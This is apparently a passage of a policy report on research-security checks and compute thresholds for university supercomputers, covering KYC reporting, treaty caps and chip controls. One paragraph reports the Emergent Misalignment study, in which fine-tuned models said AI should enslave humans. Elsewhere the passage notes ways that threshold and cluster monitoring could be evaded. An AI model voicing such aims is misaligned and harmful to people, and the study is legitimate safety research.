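Universities face new checks on top of many old ones. The Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026) lists the existing duties over several pages. Universities that receive NSF money must report every year any gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from countries of concern. Senior researchers must certify that they don't belong to certain foreign talent programmes. By February 2026, five federal agencies had announced security training requirements. The association published the list to persuade Congress not to duplicate these rules, so it had an interest in making the list look long.

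Some of the burden is smaller than the list suggests. All five agencies accept the same training course, so a professor with grants from three of them shouldn't need to take three courses. The course comes from a centre that the NSF is funding with $67 million over five years.

The cost in hours is uncertain. The NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work, and with about 43,000 proposals a year this comes to 5.16 million hours, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access*. That is the cost of the whole application, and it would be misleading to blame security rules for it. Suppose that checking everyone against 12 lists took two hours per proposal. The total would be

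43,000 × 2 = 86,000 hours

a year, which is a 1.7% increase and about as much as 43 full-time employees could do. The two hours are only an assumption, but the average increase would probably be small unless the checks were much slower than that.

The average obscures two problems. Difficult cases take much longer, since someone may have to work out whether a co-author's institute belongs to a listed university, and officials have reason to be cautious. The University of Kentucky told researchers in *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026) that it had $37.3 million in NSF funding in the 2026 fiscal year. An official who approves a doubtful co-author gains little and could put some of that money at risk. Steptoe advises universities to move grant applications from individual professors to central review, which would catch more mistakes but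 also give the most cautious office a say in every project.

### Why outside scrutiny needs public machines

AI companies have far more computing power than the academics who might check their claims. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Because of this gap, often called the compute divide, the companies building AI systems are also the best equipped to test them.

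Independent researchers don't always need much hardware. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Some of the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. One of the models was open and had 32 billion parameters. Researchers can repeat that kind of experiment on a few modern GPUs.

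Studying the largest open models takes more. To see what happens inside a model while it runs, a researcher normally has to load all its parameters into the GPUs' memory. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, they take up

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than ten chips. The typical academic in the survey cited earlier could use four. Storing each parameter in a single byte would halve the requirement, but the model still wouldn't fit.

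The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, avoids this problem by running large open models on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Researchers elsewhere send it experiments and get back measurements from inside the model, so hundreds of people don't have to find their own server. But like the science gateways described earlier, it gives many people access to the hardware through one service. If centres had to shut down every gateway that couldn't identify each user to the standard required for a full account, this kind of research could become harder for people whose colleges can't vouch for them.

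Replication needs the most computing power. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland with AMD chips, and once on a commercial cluster with Nvidia chips. The two versions performed almost identically, which suggested that the result didn't depend on the hardware. Few academics could do the same with a newer model. Training the smaller Apertus model again would take about 500,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which is 11 times the average award in the ACCESS round described earlier.

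Public supercomputers don't help much with studying closed models, because the companies keep the weights. Outsiders can test those models only as customers or by invitation, however much hardware they have. Losing access to a supercomputer would therefore mainly harm research on open models and on how training works. That still includes a lot of safety research, since findings from open models often help researchers decide what to look for in closed ones.

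### Would controls widen the divide?

Access controls don't remove any chips from universities. If ACCESS closes a Chinese user's account, somebody else gets the hours, and Moolenaar asked the NSF whether Americans had been waiting for them. He had a point on that narrow question. By a rough estimate, the eight users whom ACCESS removed had 32 GPUs, which is about 280,000 GPU-hours a year if they kept them busy all year, enough for six average Maximize awards. Six awards would do very little to close the gap between universities and companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips.

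Controls seem more likely to widen the gap between rich and poor universities. Allen and Taufer found that median spending on computing research at major research universities was $6.1 million in states that receive special NSF support because they win few federal grants, and $14.9 million in other states. A university in the higher-spending group can hire another compliance officer, but at a smaller one the professor may have to do the screening herself. Smaller colleges were also the ones that had trouble with ACCESS's login system.

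The effect on academia's ability to compete with industry depends largely on whether researchers stay. The NSF's ban covers only NSF-funded research, so a researcher tired of certifying collaborators could move to a company with more GPUs. Some would have left anyway for the salary, and no study appears to have separated the two reasons.

A control aimed at very large training runs would hinder academic scrutiny much less. None of the academic projects described here, including Apertus, reached 10^25 FLOP, and a researcher inspecting a downloaded model would use a tiny fraction of that compute. The main danger would be a threshold so low that ordinary replications needed special permission.

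### Affiliation checks and the risk of scandal

Supporters of affiliation checks can fairly say that the checks spare most foreign researchers. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas or a Chinese professor at a German university keeps their account unless they have ties to a listed institution. The 64% figure for AI doctorates is therefore a good argument against a rule like NASA's, but a much weaker one against the four-list rule at ACCESS.

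In practice, the distinction can be unclear, as it was when ACCESS decided to require staff approval for all international users. An approval that takes a day barely delays research, but a long wait might lead a professor to choose a collaborator in the United States instead. ACCESS could help show whether delays discourage international collaboration by publishing how long approvals take and how many applicants withdraw, without naming anyone.

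Supporters can also argue that controls protect open research from a political backlash. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, and the NSF award that pays for it is due to end in 2027. If reporters found that a Chinese military university had been running jobs on American machines while officials were deciding what should follow the award, the programme could lose money or close. Removing a few dozen users would be a small loss by comparison. A closure would most hurt researchers who can't afford to rent GPUs.

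I find this a good reason to enforce the existing lists properly, but it can justify almost any further restriction, since some collaboration will always look bad in a newspaper. The argument also holds only if a programme under political pressure can keep most of its work going by giving up a little, and that hasn't always happened. UDN relayed a September 2025 report by two House committees that had investigated nine joint institutes run by American and Chinese universities. Eight had closed after the committees took an interest, including one that Berkeley ran with Tsinghua, a university that still wasn't on the restricted lists the following summer.

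## Which kinds of control would fit a university cluster?

Extra review for the few projects that request very large amounts of computing is probably the best way to prevent unsupervised near-frontier training on a university cluster. Operators already have the figures they need, and the review would affect very few users. Keeping named foreign institutions off the machine would still require a check on each user. The other three designs compared here fit universities less well: know-your-customer (KYC) reporting, an international register of clusters with caps on training, and checks built into chips.

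| Design | Trigger | Who enforces it | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening every user | An employer or name on a government list | PIs, the allocation programme and each centre | People who openly work for a listed institution | Borrowed accounts, hidden second jobs, and training by anyone unlisted | Checks on thousands of people, most of them harmless |
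| Review of very large allocations | GPU-hours requested | The allocation programme or the centre | Large training runs, before they start | Small projects, and hours awarded by another route | A few hundred staff hours a year |
| KYC reporting | Total computing supplied to one customer | The provider, under the Commerce Department | Large customers whose identity or purpose is doubtful | Runs below the threshold and, without new powers, in-house runs | Low for universities, because few projects would qualify |
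| Register with training caps | Cluster size and training FLOP | Governments and international inspectors | Large runs on any known machine | Hidden clusters | Inspections, delays and a ban on some academic projects |
| Checks built into chips | A chip's location, connections, licence or workload | Chip makers and governments | Diverted chips, oversized clusters and false reports | Who the user is, and chips without the feature | Years of development and new hardware |

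### Counting people or counting computing

Screening is the only one of the five designs that does not depend on how much compute a user requests. A student with a small weather model gets the same check as a team requesting half the machine.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues against a blanket ban on remote use by Chinese organisations. A buyer in China can pool chips with others, and the United States can't take them back once they are sold. A remote user gets no chips to pool, and the provider can cut off access at any time. The paper's proposal would require a licence only when the computing supplied to a listed institution exceeds a high threshold, whereas the NSF's instruction to its centres has no minimum.

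This argument is persuasive for frontier AI, where the amount of computing matters most. It is weaker for military simulation, because a small account can produce a useful result, and closing the account afterwards doesn't take that result back. A funder mainly worried about simulation therefore has a reason to screen small users.

### The thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so splitting the run between two machines doesn't avoid it. The Commission can change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve. These duties apply to the company or institution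 that develops the model and puts it on the market, not to a supercomputing centre that only hosts the training.

The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The model must also generate language, images or video, and perform a wide range of tasks competently, so a weather model probably wouldn't qualify. Both original Apertus models fall between this threshold and the higher one. The smaller took about 7.2×10^23 FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb used earlier.

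The EU AI Act treats academic research generously. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* also excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

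A German university could therefore train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER, use it only for research, and have no duties under the act. If it then published the weights, it would struggle to claim that the model was solely for research, because any company could download them. Lawyers could still argue over whether a free release by a university counts as putting a model on the market. But people worried about unsupervised training would want someone outside the university to know about the run while it was happening, and the act wouldn't ensure that.

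California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and also counts later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Many large universities take in more than that, so the compute threshold keeps them out, rather than their revenue. The larger Apertus model used about a fifteenth of the compute threshold. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would ideally belong to the University of California.

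An earlier federal rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, but it exempted small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. The White House cited universities as an example of the buyers it wanted to exempt. BIS abandoned the rule that May, before most of it applied.

The exemption of 1,700 H100s was large by academic standards. It was more than four times the size of a 400-H100 cluster and more than twice the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote use. An exempt order could therefore have supported a training run above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, which 1,700 H100s running continuously at 40% utilisation would pass in less than six months.

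### Applying the thresholds to real machines

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The table scales this figure by the number of chips to show how long each group would take to reach five thresholds. The international proposal discussed below would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
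|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (typical academic user) | 1.2×10^22 | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 | 4.9×10^22 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 400 (campus cluster) | 1.2×10^24 | 18 hours | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 5,400 (Isambard-AI) | 1.7×10^25 | 1.3 hours | 13 hours | 5 days | 54 days | 18 months |
| 24,000 (JUPITER) | 7.4×10^25 | 18 minutes | 3 hours | 29 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

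These times would roughly double at the 21% utilisation in the Apertus estimate.

California's threshold affects almost no academic machine. Even JUPITER would have to run one model for four months to reach it. The exceptions are at US government laboratories, where El Capitan would need about two months and Solstice, if the partners build it as announced, about 12 days. The large European machines could reach the EU threshold, but an ordinary campus cluster could not.

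A researcher with four H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 73 days, well within the length of an ordinary project, and a campus cluster could reach it overnight.

### The 16-chip proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, aimed at stopping anyone from building AI that is far better than humans at all mental tasks until they know how to do it safely. Developers could train models freely up to 10^22 FLOP, would need approval between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not exceed 10^24. For further training of a model that predates the treaty, the ban would start at 10^23.

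Under the draft, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Its examples include three eight-GPU servers in one building and "every supercomputer". Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. Their estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which is why it differs from the five years in the table. They also note that few individuals own that much hardware, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

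Many universities have clusters above the limit. The Princeton cluster of 319 GPUs described earlier is equivalent to about 100 H100s, or six times the limit. If three professors each put one eight-GPU server into a shared campus machine, those three servers would exceed it. The university would have to register the location, type and number of its chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

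A university might also have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because the owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers do. Researchers who already log in remotely might hardly notice. Under the draft, countries are also asked to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers. That doesn't suit a supercomputer that runs both AI and simulation, though according to the commentary this separation isn't strictly necessary.

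The approval process would be much harder on researchers. Suppose the chemist trains her molecule-binding model on four H100s for 90 days, which uses just over 10^22 FLOP. She would have to report all her training code and data beforehand. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be there in person and approve the run in writing, and she could use only techniques on an approved list.

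She would probably get permission eventually. The draft encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, and the treaty's technical body could create exceptions for activities it considered safe. But the draft has no general exemption for academics. A computer scientist testing a new kind of network at the same scale would have more trouble, because a new technique wouldn't be on the list. Some research on better training methods for general-purpose AI would be prohibited however little computing it used, and so would teaching or publishing it.

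The treaty would have banned the larger original Apertus model, which used nearly seven times the maximum permitted compute, and required approval for the smaller one. If the original model predated the treaty, the extra training for the larger Apertus 1.5 would also have been illegal, because it used 8.4×10^23 FLOP, more than eight times the limit for such training.

The experiment on insecure code described earlier could go ahead. If each of its 6,000 examples contained 1,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take

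6 × 32 billion × 6 million ≈ 1.2×10^18 FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the monitoring threshold. Much academic safety research on existing models would therefore be unaffected, while public projects to build new ones would mostly end.

Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They also expect better algorithms to soon make any limit set at today's frontier too permissive. If they are right about the danger, a blanket exemption for universities would be a mistake, since a government that wanted to cheat could run its project through a university. Someone who expects models of Apertus's size to be harmless for the foreseeable future will find the drawbacks far too great.

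Enforcement would also be uneven. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed agreements and argues that finding hidden clusters would be the first task to become impractical as thresholds fell. Satellites can reliably spot facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Governments could also use sales records and whistleblowers, but inspectors could still miss 400 chips in a warehouse, while they would immediately find a cluster of that size that a university advertises.

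The treaty wouldn't do much to keep named foreign institutions out either. It restricts chip sales to countries that don't join but, as drafted, lets those countries keep using monitored chips remotely. It would also put inspectors representing China inside American computing centres, which Moolenaar would presumably object to.

### Know-your-customer reporting

Egan and Heim wanted their scheme to affect only a handful of developers. They suggested starting at the compute used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2×10^25 FLOP. Isambard-AI would take about three and a half months to perform that much computation. The average Maximize award, at 40% utilisation on H100s, would provide less than one three-hundredth of it.

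The provider would measure usage with the chip-hours it already records for billing, with warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would have to identify the customer before the project crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Borderline cases seem even less likely at a university, where review panels divide the machine among many projects.

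It is less clear whether a university counts as a provider. A centre that gives computing time to outside researchers fits Egan and Heim's definition, since it supplies access to computing power. A professor using her own university's cluster is closer to a technology company using its own data centre. Egan and Heim think that such in-house use might belong in the scheme, but that the government would probably need new legal authority to include it.

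The checks are a poor match for academic work. A provider might ask for proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the names of anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company. A university usually has no such owners, and its president probably knows nothing about the project. Staff need to know who the principal investigator is, who else will use the allocation, who is paying, and what the team will do with the model. Some of the proposed warning signs, such as managers with ties to institutions in a country of concern or large data transfers to and from such a country, would be common at any research university. So few projects exceed the threshold that staff could look into each one, but a lower threshold would produce many more false alarms.

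Customers might also split a project to stay below the threshold. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones, and doing so to avoid a report is now a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare records, though antitrust law might restrict what competitors can share. Publicly funded centres should find comparing records easier, because ACCESS already keeps a common record of the hours it awards.

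The history of bank reporting also shows the risk of relying on good will. Banks largely ignored the reporting law for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Funders can enforce controls at universities more simply, by withholding the next grant.

### Checks inside the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes four ways to build controls into AI chips. A chip could produce reports on training that outsiders can verify, prove which other chips it is connected to, prove its location, or run only with a valid licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine hardware controls like these with a cap on the number of operations, a register of chips and know-your-customer checks on buyers.

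Tools such as location checks are useful when a regulator can't trust the owner of the chips, which is rarely the main problem at a university. A location check can show that a smuggled chip is in the wrong country, but it can't detect a researcher in Beijing logging in to a machine in Texas, because the chip is still in Texas.

On a shared machine, dozens of projects may use the same GPU in a month, so a counter inside it would combine their work unless it also recorded which project was running. The scheduler already has that information. A limit on how many chips can work together would make a large training run harder, but it could also stop a climate simulation that needs thousands of GPUs. The controls would have to work on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, because Frontier and El Capitan use AMD's.

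Most of this technology isn't ready. Designers still have to prevent tampering, protect private data and keep costs down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret. The companies would then have to manufacture new chips or retrofit old ones, and universities keep their machines for years. The hardware paper recommends concentrating on frontier developers because that is more practical and desirable than trying to cover academics and start-ups.

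### Turning allocation review into a checkpoint

A supercomputing programme could add a check on large training runs without waiting for new chips or a treaty, because it already reviews requests for computing time and its panel can refuse the largest ones.

The simplest trigger would be a number of GPU-hours. By the upper bound described earlier, a project needs at least 280,000 H100-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 140,000 in 8-bit. A cautious programme might set its threshold at 140,000. Either number is well below what a near-frontier run would need, which provides a margin for researchers who hold several awards and for improvements in algorithms.

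Few projects would reach the threshold. The 90 projects in the ACCESS Maximize round of September 2024 shared a little over 4 million GPU-hours, so at most about 14 could have received 280,000 or more, and at most about 28 could have received 140,000 or more. The true numbers were probably lower, because the other projects also received hours. INCITE awards would usually qualify, since the average award is equivalent to about a million H100-hours. At the two hours per project assumed earlier, reviewing 130 projects a year would take 260 hours of staff time.

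Applicants could answer the extra questions on one page, stating whether they will train a model from scratch or from an existing one, how many parameters and training tokens it will involve, whether they will release the weights, and whether anyone else is supplying computing. The reviewer can then check the answers against the request. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8×10^22 FLOP, or 34,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the applicant requests 700,000 H100-hours, the reviewer should ask what the rest are for. The applicant may have a good reason, such as failed runs or many small experiments, but should be able to explain it.

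A chemist or physicist on the panel may not be able to judge what a language model could do, so the panel could ask an AI specialist to read the few proposals that exceed the threshold. ACCESS would also have to ask these questions even when a funder has already reviewed the science, because the funder's reviewers may not have considered the model's capabilities.

The more serious weakness is that the largest runs, like the one for Apertus, may not go through a panel, so a check that applied only to ordinary proposals could miss the projects it was meant to find. The check should therefore apply whenever an operator reserves that many hours for one project, however the project got them.

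### What the new operations centre could decide

The United States has a chance to make these changes while it reorganises its national programmes. Allen and Taufer report that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and the team is working out how a permanent NAIRR should operate. The ACCESS award is due to end in 2027, so the centre may have to make some of these decisions within months.

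A university could start by publishing a GPU-hour threshold for extra review, along with the questions that go with it. Everyone would then know in advance which projects need the review, and a student who wants four GPUs wouldn't have to fill in another form. The threshold will need regular revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a compute threshold when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute, which would be easier to defend than an official's guess.

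Identity checks need a separate decision. The NSF will probably require screening for listed institutions whatever the project's size, but the centre could carry out each check once and share the result with every site. It could also accept another form of proof from colleges that don't belong to a login federation. Otherwise it would risk repeating ACCESS's difficulties in a programme meant partly to widen access.

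The centre will also have to decide which computing hours count toward the threshold. Companies contributed cloud credits and other computing to the NAIRR pilot, so one research team could have an award on a public machine and another from a company, each below the threshold but together above it. The centre could require principal investigators to declare all the computing for a project and ask providers to confirm the figures.

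It has no authority over the Energy Department's laboratories, campus clusters or machines abroad, but it could publish its forms and thresholds for others to copy. It should also arrange to take over ACCESS's project records before the ACCESS award ends. Without those records, a team that had used several hundred thousand GPU-hours would look like a new applicant in 2027.
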